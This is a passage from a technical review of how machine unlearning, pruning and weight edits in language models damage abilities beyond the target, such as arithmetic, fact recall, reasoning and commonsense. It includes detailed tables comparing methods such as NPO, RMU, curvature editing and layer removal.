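| NPO, retain training | 27 | 55% | 60% |
| NPO, drift penalty | 30 | 54% | 62% |
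| RMU | 55 | 75% | 75% |
| Task vector | 35 | 63% | 81% |
| TAU | 28 | 34% | 60% |

Eight of the nine methods harmed shared facts more than facts found only in the retain set, even though the shared facts had more support in the remaining documents and the retrained model recalled them better. The ninth method, RMU, harmed both equally.

The sizes of the losses are less informative than this difference, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method only after the first pass through the data that brought its score on facts unique to the retain set below 70. Every method therefore had to do some damage. The methods also removed very different amounts of the target. RMU appears to do little damage, but it left the target score at 55, ten times the retrained model's. NPO appears to do more damage when retain training is added, but that version also ran for longer and removed more of the target.

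### Arithmetic against recalled facts

Jeung and colleagues also tested the models on six general benchmarks. They concluded that performance stayed fairly stable, which is true of TriviaQA and MMLU but not of GSM8K. The figures below again show retention relative to the retrained model.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 98% | 93% | 47% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 97% | 99% | 74% |
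| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 100% | 95% | 58% |
| NPO | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| NPO, retain training | 99% | 91% | 61% |
| NPO, drift penalty | 98% | 92% | 58% |
| RMU | 98% | 94% | 105% |
| Task vector | 102% | 100% | 99% |
| TAU | 97% | 88% | 42% |

After plain gradient ascent, the model scored 12.5% on GSM8K, compared with 26.8% for the retrained model. The standard error of each score is about one point, so the gap isn't noise. Five other methods also lowered the GSM8K score by at least a quarter. The loss is much less visible in the average over the six benchmarks, which fell by only three points with gradient ascent. GSM8K accounts for about four-fifths of that fall.

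Most of these methods hurt performance on arithmetic word problems much more than on closed-book recall. RMU and plain NPO may have preserved GSM8K scores partly because they removed less of the target knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the task-vector method removed slightly more of it than gradient ascent with retain training did, yet barely changed the GSM8K score.

Gradient ascent may have lowered the GSM8K score by damaging the model's ability to write a long, orderly answer, which TriviaQA doesn't require, rather than its ability to calculate. The same uncertainty applies to model editing. The results also come from one model and one forgotten document, and they don't show how RMU affects models trained to reason at length.

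### Damage in unrelated domains

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads beyond the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the scores of the tokens to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions.

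Su and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. In all six combinations of model and method, average perplexity rose most on the unlearned passages, less on text about the same topic, and least on text about other topics. For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote a closed-book multiple-choice quiz about the passages.

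| Passages tested | Perplexity multiplied by | Quiz accuracy before | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

Quiz accuracy fell about 80% as much on other topics as on the same topic, and the difference of 0.7 points could easily be noise on a quiz of a thousand questions. The difference was clearer in perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, which rose 249% on the same topic and 131% on the others.

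This was also a poor tradeoff, because the model lost about one point on unrelated topics for every three it lost on the target, and it still answered 52% of the questions about the passages it was meant to forget. The loss on unrelated topics is close to the drop of one or two points that gradient ascent caused on MMLU and TriviaQA in DUSK.

The choice of method mattered much more than the distance. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forgotten passages by nearly 13, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by only 5% to 65%. Because NPO and UNDIAL caused much less forgetting, their lower collateral damage doesn't show that they are more selective. Some topics were easier to damage than others, and Su and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the damage in advance.

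### Commonsense, science and facts about other people

Neither of these studies included a standard test of commonsense. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) used seven general tests after making models forget one real person at a time. It counts WinoGrande and COPA (which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event) as tests of commonsense. It counts HellaSwag and LAMBADA (which asks for the last word of a passage) as tests of language, and ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and PubMedQA (a set of questions about medical research) as tests of science.

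The researchers' own method doesn't need a collection of texts about the person. It prompts the model for short facts and longer descriptions of the person, then applies gradient ascent or NPO to the replies. They compared this with running the same two algorithms on Wikipedia articles. They stopped each run once the model could neither name the person from a description nor supply facts about them. This makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed number of steps, although NPO on Wikipedia did not always reach that point.

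| Model and method | Facts about other people | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 100% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia | 12.4% | 45.0% |
| NPO on Wikipedia | 31.4% | 57.1% |
| Gradient ascent on the model's own replies | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 100% | 57.6% |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia | 20.6% | 43.0% |
| NPO on Wikipedia | 61.1% | 52.7% |
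| Gradient ascent on the model's own replies | 70.3% | 55.1% |

The averages can't show whether commonsense fell more than science, but they do show that the combined loss was much smaller than the loss of facts about other people. Guessing on the seven tests would give an average of about 30%, so after gradient ascent on Wikipedia, Mistral kept about 47% of its margin above chance on those tests but only 12% of the facts about others. The starting score of 100% slightly overstates what the original models knew, because Yamashita and colleagues kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly.

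The test of whether the models could still name other people from a description is harder to interpret. A prompt telling Mistral to behave as if it had never known the target, with no change to the weights, cut its success at naming other people to 33% but left 84% of the facts about them intact. Some of the losses in naming after unlearning may therefore come from a general reluctance to name anyone.

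A smaller experiment suggests that names are unusually easy to damage. In both Mistral and Llama, a single step of gradient ascent raised the loss on proper nouns more than twice as much as the loss on common nouns. An average over all facts could hide this difference.

### Protecting harmless science

Damage to nearby knowledge matters most when the target is dangerous, since a model that forgets how to make a virus more transmissible may also get worse at vaccine research. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to prevent this by collecting harmless questions that closely resemble the hazardous ones. The method finds the main directions of the activations that these questions produce, and then makes the weight change ignore them:

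ΔW′ = ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

The columns of V are the protected directions. As in concept erasure, (I − VVᵀ) projects them out, so the change has no effect on an activation that lies entirely along them. AlphaEdit protects old facts from new ones in much the same way. In the attention matrices that Ronchetti edited, 8% of the dimensions covered 95% of the harmless activations' squared length, which left most dimensions available for unlearning.

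In Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on the matching harmless questions stayed at 100%. In Gemma-3-4B, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version that edits the weights in one step lowered Gemma's accuracy on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge only from 41.1% to 39.1%. The harmless knowledge survived, but Gemma also kept much of the hazardous knowledge. The mathematical guarantee covers only activations like those in the sample, so it does not extend to arithmetic or other sciences.

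### Damage across languages

Unlearning in one language can damage a model's performance in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B facts about 200 fictional authors in ten languages, then made it forget two of the authors in one language at a time. They measured the rise in perplexity on ordinary web text in all ten languages.

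Unlearning in English raised perplexity by an average of 0.55, and unlearning in Farsi raised it by an average of 1.44. After unlearning in Farsi, perplexity rose most in Farsi itself, by 2.57, but it also rose by an average of about 1.3 in the other nine languages.

The results of Farashah and colleagues don't support their suggestion that unlearning is more disruptive in languages with less training text because those languages have less robust representations. The average rise was 0.98 for the four languages with the most resources, 1.02 for the middle three and 0.98 for the three with the fewest. Unlearning in Hebrew or Indonesian did less harm than in French, Arabic or Japanese, which all have more resources. Unlearning was unusually safe in English and unusually risky in Farsi, but the amount of training text doesn't explain why.

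Despite the extra perplexity, the model may not have lost much knowledge. The researchers also computed a utility score from questions about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and the world. With gradient ascent plus retain training, the average score across the ten languages fell from 0.47 to 0.46, whether they unlearned in English or Farsi.

The intended forgetting stayed largely within one language. After unlearning in English with the same method, the average probability of the forgotten answers fell from 0.98 to zero in English but only to 0.86 in Hindi. Making the model forget the authors in every language would require unlearning in several, and each round might cause more damage.

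### When a loss is correct

So far, "damage" has meant any loss outside the target. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend a stricter standard that would count some of those losses as success. If D is all the training data and F is the forget set, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves chance, so the exact definition compares the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. A looser version allows a small distance between them:

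distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

where τ is a chosen tolerance. Under this standard, collateral damage is what the unlearned model has lost relative to the retrained one, not relative to the original.

The measured collateral damage depends on the baseline. In DUSK, the original model scored 88.7 on facts found only in the retain set, but the retrained model scored 84.8. A method that lowered the score by 3.9 points would have matched retraining, and so done no collateral damage by that standard. The losses on GSM8K still count as damage, because the retrained model kept its arithmetic ability.

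Yoon and colleagues describe a case in which a model should lose some of a general ability. Suppose a company trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions produced by another company's model, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. The company must later make the model unlearn the solutions. If the model then refuses to answer the original questions but solves new problems just as well, it still benefits from the forbidden data. A model retrained without that data would be worse at mathematics, so the unlearned model should be too. A fall in its GSM8K score to the retrained model's level, but no further, would then be evidence of success.

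The standard can also require a model to keep knowledge that someone wants removed. If a newspaper withdraws an article about an earthquake but Wikipedia describes the same earthquake, a model retrained without the article would still know about the earthquake.

That outcome is no use to a developer who wants a chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb, whichever texts it learned this from, and to keep all its harmless abilities. Yoon and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate but argue that it is suppression, not unlearning, and needs its own name and tests. They class gradient ascent and NPO as ways to suppress outputs and RMU as a way to obscure internal representations, since none of them generally guarantees a match with retraining.

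If retraining a large model just to check an unlearning method is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues say researchers can use a stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the forget set was introduced. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", if each qualified term came with a clear guarantee and a baseline to match.

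Whether a loss counts as damage depends more on the baseline than on what the method is called. When the goal is suppression, the natural baseline is the original model, and any loss of a harmless ability counts against the method. When the goal is data removal, the baseline is a model retrained without the data. Su and colleagues had no retrained model, so some of the loss they found on the same topic might also have occurred with retraining. The loss on unrelated topics almost certainly would not have, because removing 50 Wikipedia passages from a vast training corpus would hardly change what a model knows about everything else.

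## Does logical reasoning outlast arithmetic and recalled facts when parts of the weights are removed?

Most unlearning methods need a set of texts to forget, but researchers can also work out which parts of the weights matter least and remove those without choosing any texts. In one experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, logical reasoning remained almost intact, recall of facts declined, and arithmetic declined most. The order of damage differs with other ways of removing weights. Another edit to the same model preserved recall of facts, and models that reason at length have performed badly after losing half their weights.

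Goodfire's post *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* explains part of the appeal of the company's experiment by quoting the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suggested that models might improve if people could remove some of their knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". That can work only if reasoning doesn't depend on the parts of the model that hold the knowledge.

### What loss curvature measures

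A direction in a weight matrix is a pattern of small changes to its entries. A direction has high curvature if the loss climbs steeply when the weights move either way along it, and low curvature if the loss hardly changes.

Calculating all of this exactly is impractical. A matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million weights, and its full curvature table has an entry for every pair of them, about 2 × 10¹⁵ in all. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use an established shortcut called K-FAC:

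F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the curvature table. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering the matrix. G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the matrix's output, which measures how a small change in that output affects the loss. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For the matrix above, A and G together have only about 137 million entries.

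A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Adding εuvᵀ to the matrix, where ε is a small number and u and v are vectors of length 1, changes its output by ε(v·a)u. This changes the loss by roughly ε(v·a)(u·g). The curvature along uvᵀ is the average of (v·a)²(u·g)² over many tokens. K-FAC treats the two factors as unrelated and multiplies their averages:

curvature ≈ average of (v·a)² × average of (u·g)²

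A direction therefore has high curvature if inputs often activate v and the loss is often sensitive to u.

Earlier research linked memorized examples to high curvature, but this edit removes memorized text by deleting low-curvature directions. The two results are consistent because the edit averages curvature over many inputs. Suppose one direction has v·a = 1 on each of 1,000 inputs, while another has v·a = 10 on a single input and zero on the rest. If the second factor is the same for both, the second direction is 100 times as sharply curved on its one input. But its average of (v·a)² is 100/1,000 = 0.1, compared with 1 for the first direction. Directions that many inputs share therefore have a higher average than directions that only a few inputs use.

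### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public, to calculate A and G. They then rewrote each weight matrix W as a sum of components:

W = sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

The vectors uᵢ are the eigenvectors of G, and the vectors vⱼ are those of A. Each component's curvature is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the matching eigenvalues. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

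The edit may keep only a small minority of the components. For example, if G had eigenvalues 3 and 1, and A had 4 and 1, the four products would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total of 20, so the edit would delete the other three.

The researchers applied this to layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, changing the two MLP matrices that read from the residual stream. They tested memorization on passages that the original model could continue word for word for 48 tokens after seeing the previous 64. The edited model could do this for only 3.4% of them. It completed 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations, down from 99.9%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

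### What survived

The researchers tested the edited model on several kinds of task and compared its scores with the original model's.

| Kind of task | Raw retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book recall | 93–99% |
| Closed-book recall | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% |

Commonsense reasoning held up about as well as logical reasoning. The model's score fell from 75.1% to 73.1% on CommonsenseQA and from 77.2% to 75.5% on WinoGrande. It kept 96% of its margin above chance on the first test and 94% on the second, so the test format doesn't explain why commonsense held up better than recall or arithmetic.

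On TriviaQA, the edited model's closed-book score fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but its score with a relevant passage in the prompt fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. This suggests that the model could still use information in its prompt.

The model lost far more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. It lost 78% of its original accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, but remained nearly as accurate as before at naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. Merullo and colleagues ranked these kinds of fact by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact ranking.

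MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shows a similar split between subjects. Mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science went from 26.1% to 26.3%, a difference of one question. Business, chemistry and physics, which also involve calculation, lost 4 to 6 points. Health did too, which suggests that lost facts also contributed.

The effect on logical reasoning varied by task. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) puzzles about the order of objects rose by 4.4 points with three objects, stayed the same with five and fell by 2.4 with seven. These changes could all be noise, since each task has only 250 questions. But accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% at counting the objects in a list, and from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic. It also fell from 70.8% to 62.4% at judging whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, a loss of 40% of the margin over guessing. Reasoning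 seems to have survived best in tasks that involved little counting or calculation.

### A correct plan with the wrong sum

One GSM8K problem shows the damage to arithmetic in isolation. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many sheep do the three have together?

The original model calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps, including both multiplications, but gave the final sum as 220. It set up the problem correctly and got only the last addition wrong. The MEMIT edits described earlier had the opposite effect on a problem about downloads, where the model calculated correctly but left out some of the months.

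Merullo and colleagues point out that some of the edited model's answers follow the original's less closely. But the edit also damaged performance on SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions that aren't posed as word problems. So misread questions and errors that build up over a long answer can't fully explain the loss in mathematics.

The paper's example of improved logic is less convincing, because the edited model reached the right answer despite a mistake in its reasoning. The problem asks for the value of "False or not (True) and False", which is False. Both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. The original model then joined this to the final False with "or" and got True, while the edited model used "and" and got False. Accuracy on these problems rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but some of that gain may also have come from errors that cancelled out, since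 there are only two possible answers.

### A different edit to the same model

The researchers compared their edit with BalancedSubnet (BSN), an unlearning method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off. BSN raises the loss on examples of memorized text while keeping it low on other text. Perplexity was similar after the two edits, at 22.8 for the curvature edit and 23.6 for BSN. The next table shows retention for both, corrected for chance where a test has fixed answer options.

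| Test | Ability | Curvature edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | logic | 118% | 97% |
| CommonsenseQA | commonsense | 96% | 95% |
| WinoGrande | commonsense | 94% | 96% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | open-book recall | 95% | 93% |
| TriviaQA | closed-book recall | 83% | 98% |
| PopQA | closed-book recall | 74% | 97% |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 66% | 90% |
| Multistep arithmetic | arithmetic | 40% | 93% |

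BSN preserved closed-book recall as well as any other ability tested, and better than open-book recall. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems still fell more than recall, but much less than with the curvature edit. BSN did the most damage to sorting words, where accuracy fell from 13.6% to 0.4%, and to choosing the natural order of adjectives, where it fell from 77.2% to 58.8%.

The order in which capabilities fail therefore doesn't depend only on the model's training. BSN also left 60% of the famous quotations intact, so it may have preserved facts partly because it removed less of what the model had memorized.

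The order in which abilities failed under the curvature edit has other limits. Merullo and colleagues reported these abilities for only one language model at one edit strength. For their smaller model, they reported only memorization and perplexity. They searched for the layers where the edit best suppressed memorized text without too much general harm, and editing other layers might give a different order. They also acknowledge that low-curvature directions might contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic rather than memorized sums.

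*CrispEdit* (2026) instead uses K-FAC to place new fact edits in low-curvature directions, to protect the model's other abilities. If the pattern in OLMo holds for other models, arithmetic and recall of rare facts are the abilities to check after such an edit.

### Removing whole components

Removing larger parts of a model can leave it with too little ability for a useful comparison between skills. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small models that combine ordinary attention with an alternative that uses less computation to carry information between tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B uses the alternative in 18 layers and ordinary attention in the other six. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs attention and its alternative, Mamba-2, side by side in each of its 36 blocks. The researchers switched off one mechanism at a time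 throughout each model.

They call mathematical reasoning the most fragile ability because GSM8K scores fell from 35% and 40% to zero in three of the four cases and to 3% in the fourth. But MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores also fell to between 21% and 26%, about what guessing would yield. The models had lost nearly all their ability on all three tests, so these results can't show which ability failed first.

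Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell less, from about 51% to between 27% and 37%. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the mechanism that uses less compute than attention left only 6% or 7% of the original margin above guessing. Removing attention left 34% of that margin in Qwen and 45% in Falcon. Commonsense was the only ability that clearly survived, and only when attention was the mechanism removed.

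A second experiment is more informative because it damaged the model only partially. Borobia and colleagues removed one mechanism from a third of Falcon's blocks at a time. The table shows how much performance remained, corrected for chance.

| Removed from Falcon | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, first third | 2% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Mamba-2, middle third | 64% | 70% | 79% | 70% |
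| Mamba-2, last third | 91% | 88% | 90% | 40% |
| Attention, first third | 9% | −1% | 73% | 10% |
| Attention, middle third | 60% | 63% | 62% | 0% |
| Attention, last third | 95% | 84% | 92% | 65% |

GSM8K scores fell most in three of the six cases. Two of these are clear, even though the researchers used only 50 GSM8K problems, which gives the partial scores standard errors of roughly 14 to 18 points. With attention removed from the middle third, the model solved none of the problems but kept about 60% of its margin on the other tests. But arithmetic did no worse than knowledge when Mamba-2 was removed from the same third. Position therefore affects the order in which capabilities break as well as the amount of damage.

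### Is TruthfulQA a fair test of recall?

TruthfulQA scores hardly changed in any of these experiments, and Borobia and colleagues describe factual discrimination as the most robust ability. This is poor evidence that recall survives, because the intact models scored only 28.5% (Qwen) and 22.3% (Falcon) on the multiple-choice version. Guessing would score somewhere around 20% to 25%, as the number of options varies between questions, so Falcon had no measurable ability to lose and Qwen had very little.

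TruthfulQA also measures something other than recall, since a model can fail it by remembering a false belief that many people have written down. Damage that erases the false belief could raise the score. Falcon's score rose from 22.3% to 26.3% when Mamba-2 was removed, and Borobia and colleagues suggest that the model may have become less confident in the misleading answers. As in the steering experiments, a severely damaged model can keep a stable TruthfulQA score. TriviaQA would be a much better measure of recall.

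### Removing whole layers

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on arithmetic because it tested calculation separately from writing. Models were given problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, and the test checked only whether the correct digit was the most likely next token. Removing a single middle layer from Llama-3.1-8B could cause a large drop in accuracy. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families to 29%.

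The wrong answers resemble the one about sheep. Asked how many eggs a flock lays each week, a pruned model correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens, each laying six eggs a day. It then calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and also got the multiplication by seven wrong.

Retraining brought back only part of the lost ability. The researchers trained the pruned models on the original models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. After more general retraining, Llama kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests with written answers.

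Some of that last gap comes from guessing. When Wang and Bagci (2026) corrected the scores from this study for chance in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, the difference between the two types of test roughly halved. After retraining, the loss on the one-digit arithmetic test was 34%, within the range of 24% to 41% for the multiple-choice tests. Removing layers clearly damages arithmetic, but the evidence that it damages arithmetic more than knowledge is weaker than the raw scores suggest.

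### Pruning individual weights

The idea that recall fails before other abilities goes back at least to Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They used SparseGPT, which removes individual weights while trying to preserve each layer's output, on four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They measured what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

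| Task | Share of weights removable |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
| Questions where the passage contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The third task is a strict test of reading, because a model that answers from memory gets it wrong. In the last task, the model was given 32 labeled sets of four numbers and had to label a new set.

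The comparison between closed-book and open-book questions is sound because both require written answers. The rule-learning result is less impressive than it looks, because two of the three kinds of rule had only two possible labels, so guessing scores 50%. A model that started at 80% could lose 4 points and stay within the limit, but it would have lost 13% of its margin over guessing.

Jin and colleagues also pruned the attention and MLP blocks of one model separately. Pruning either one had about the same effect on rule learning, but removing 60% of the MLP weights harmed closed-book recall considerably more than removing 60% of the attention weights. This fits the tracing experiments that placed much factual recall in the MLP blocks. None of the tasks tested arithmetic, commonsense or long reasoning.

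### Models that reason at length

Later work on reasoning models makes it hard to extend the 2023 result to reasoning in general. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that removing half the weights from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, made them unusable. Jin and colleagues' models could lose the same share and still answer open-book questions almost as well as before.

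Part of this fragility comes from how researchers prune. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning hurt the performance of reasoning models more than it usually hurts performance on ordinary language tasks. Some pruned models did worse and also ran slower, because they wrote longer chains of reasoning. Standard pruning methods try to preserve a model's activations on sample input text, but a reasoning model mostly processes text it wrote itself. When Lucas and colleagues added the models' own reasoning to the sample, the pruned models did significantly better.

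Where the weights are damaged may also matter less than exactly what is removed. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes research in which the MLP blocks of later layers were especially important for preserving reasoning. The curvature edit changed MLP blocks about three-quarters of the way through OLMo, yet the model could still solve logical puzzles. This may be because reasoning depends on the high-curvature directions in those blocks, which the edit kept, but nobody has tested this in a model that reasons at length.

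### Which facts and which sums?

Wang and Bagci ran the broadest comparison so far, with 16 short-answer tasks and eight models of up to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the models at random by adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons or removing layers. They also compressed the models with two pruning methods and GPTQ, which stores the weights with less precision. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under different random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under compression was similar, with a median correlation of 0.875. GPTQ was the only method under which the order barely agreed between models.

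Robustness varied within both recall and arithmetic. Recalling capital cities was among the most robust tasks in every model, while knowledge questions from MMLU were more fragile than average. Adding three numbers was more fragile than adding two, and adding four was more fragile still. Whether recall appears to outlast arithmetic could therefore depend on how well known the tested facts are and how hard the sums are.

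Wang and Bagci counted how often answers appeared in a large public collection of training text. Among questions that the intact model had answered correctly, those with rarer answers failed first in all eight models, under every kind of damage. For questions about capitals, the frequency of the city's name mattered, but the frequency of the country's name had no clear separate effect. These results support the finding that rare facts fail first in OLMo, using a more direct measure of frequency and many more kinds of damage.

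The shared order did not hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci compared added noise with pruning in four models, testing programming, instruction following, function calling and GSM8K with written reasoning. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order, and GSM8K became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. The study included no purely logical puzzles, so the evidence that logic outlasts both arithmetic and recall still comes mainly from the curvature edit.

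## How can the choice of control tasks hide damage?

Researchers usually check for collateral damage with MMLU or a few similar tests, which can miss the complete loss of another ability. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models to unlearn hazardous biology. One version of their method lowered the smaller model's score to 0% on all three reasoning tests. Yet that model's MMLU score was within half a point of its score after ordinary RMU, which left most of its reasoning ability intact.

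### Zero on reasoning, unchanged on MMLU

Both models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One has 8 billion parameters and is built on Llama, and the other has 14 billion and is built on Qwen. The forget set was biology articles, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

Ordinary RMU, which pushes activations on the forget set towards a random direction, lowered both models' accuracy on hazardous questions to about 31%, close to chance. But on about 20% of those questions, the 8B model's written reasoning still contained relevant information. Wang and colleagues therefore had the models write reasoning about pieces of the forget set, and applied RMU to that reasoning too. Their full method, R²MU, also adds LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with worked reasoning, to the retain data to protect reasoning.

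| Model and method | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B, ordinary RMU | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B, RMU on reasoning too | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 14B, before | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| 14B, ordinary RMU | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
| 14B, RMU on reasoning too | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
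| 14B, R²MU | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

If a model guessed on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, the chance of getting none right would be 0.75¹⁹⁸, or less than one in 10²⁴. The 8B model must therefore have stopped giving usable answers, which is a different failure from losing the ability to reason. A model that could no longer follow a scientific argument but still picked a letter would have scored about 25%. The zeros on AIME and MATH-500 are ambiguous because a model that never finishes an answer scores zero even if it could have solved the problem.

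The MMLU score probably held up because MMLU doesn't usually require the model to write anything.

Using Wikipedia as the retain set probably contributed to the collapse. Reasoning about viruses shares a lot with reasoning about anything else, including words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Wikipedia contains hardly any such text, so training could disrupt the model's reasoning on every subject without much penalty.

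The 14B model broke down only partly. It still solved about a quarter of the MATH-500 problems, but its 17.7% on GPQA Diamond is below chance, so some of its replies were probably unusable. After unlearning with NPO instead, the same model scored zero on all three reasoning tests.

### One method, opposite orders

Ordinary RMU damaged different abilities in the two models. The next table shows how much of each ability remained.

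| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond, corrected | MMLU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 78% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| 14B | 62% | 78% | 62% | 89% |

The AIME scores are noisy, and the 14B model's fall from 53.3% to 33.3% is a difference of only six problems. The contrast between MATH-500 and MMLU is much more reliable. The 14B model lost 21 points on MATH-500, about nine times the standard error, and 5 points on MMLU. The 8B model lost nothing on MATH-500 but 7 points on MMLU. A researcher who tested only the 8B model would conclude that knowledge is more fragile than mathematics, and one who tested only the 14B model would conclude the opposite. The models differ in both family and size, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

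Wang and colleagues also report only the average MMLU score. The 8B model's loss could be concentrated in subjects close to the forget set, such as virology, or spread across all 57.

A second experiment used STAR-1, a collection of safety prompts, and the 14B model again lost much more on MATH-500 than on MMLU. But this may not be an independent check. After RMU, the model's MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and MMLU scores are each identical to another method's score in the first experiment, so some may be copying errors.

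### Damage close to the target

MMLU can also miss damage to knowledge near the target. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested a published version of the model Zephyr-7B from which RMU had removed hazardous biology. They took keywords from the forget set, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and discarded questions that overlapped with the hazardous material. The edited model answered the remaining 105 questions in its own words, and a judge model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

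The average grade was 7.8 before unlearning and 4.5 after it. The unlearned model got the lowest grade, which usually means an incomplete or nonsensical reply, on 45.7% of the questions, while the original model never got it. For example, the unlearned model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Yet its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, and its score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, only from 81.3% to 81.2%.

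Ko and colleagues used three other methods to remove 50 harmful exchanges about topics such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B. All three also did much more damage than MMLU scores indicated. One of them, LLMU, combines gradient ascent, retain training, and training on mismatched answers to the harmful questions.

| Method | Change on MMLU | Change on TruthfulQA | Harmless nearby questions given the lowest grade |
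|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | −1.1 points | 0.0 points | 45.7% |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | −1.9 points | +2.1 points | 75.2% |
| LLMU | −2.3 points | +4.7 points | 38.5% |
| NPO, retain training | +0.1 points | +1.5 points | 31.7% |

The nearby questions are closer to the target than MMLU's are, and they require written rather than multiple-choice answers. We can't tell from Ko and colleagues' results how much each difference matters. Suslik and colleagues erased a topic and then asked the same questions in both formats. They found that both distance and format affected the result.

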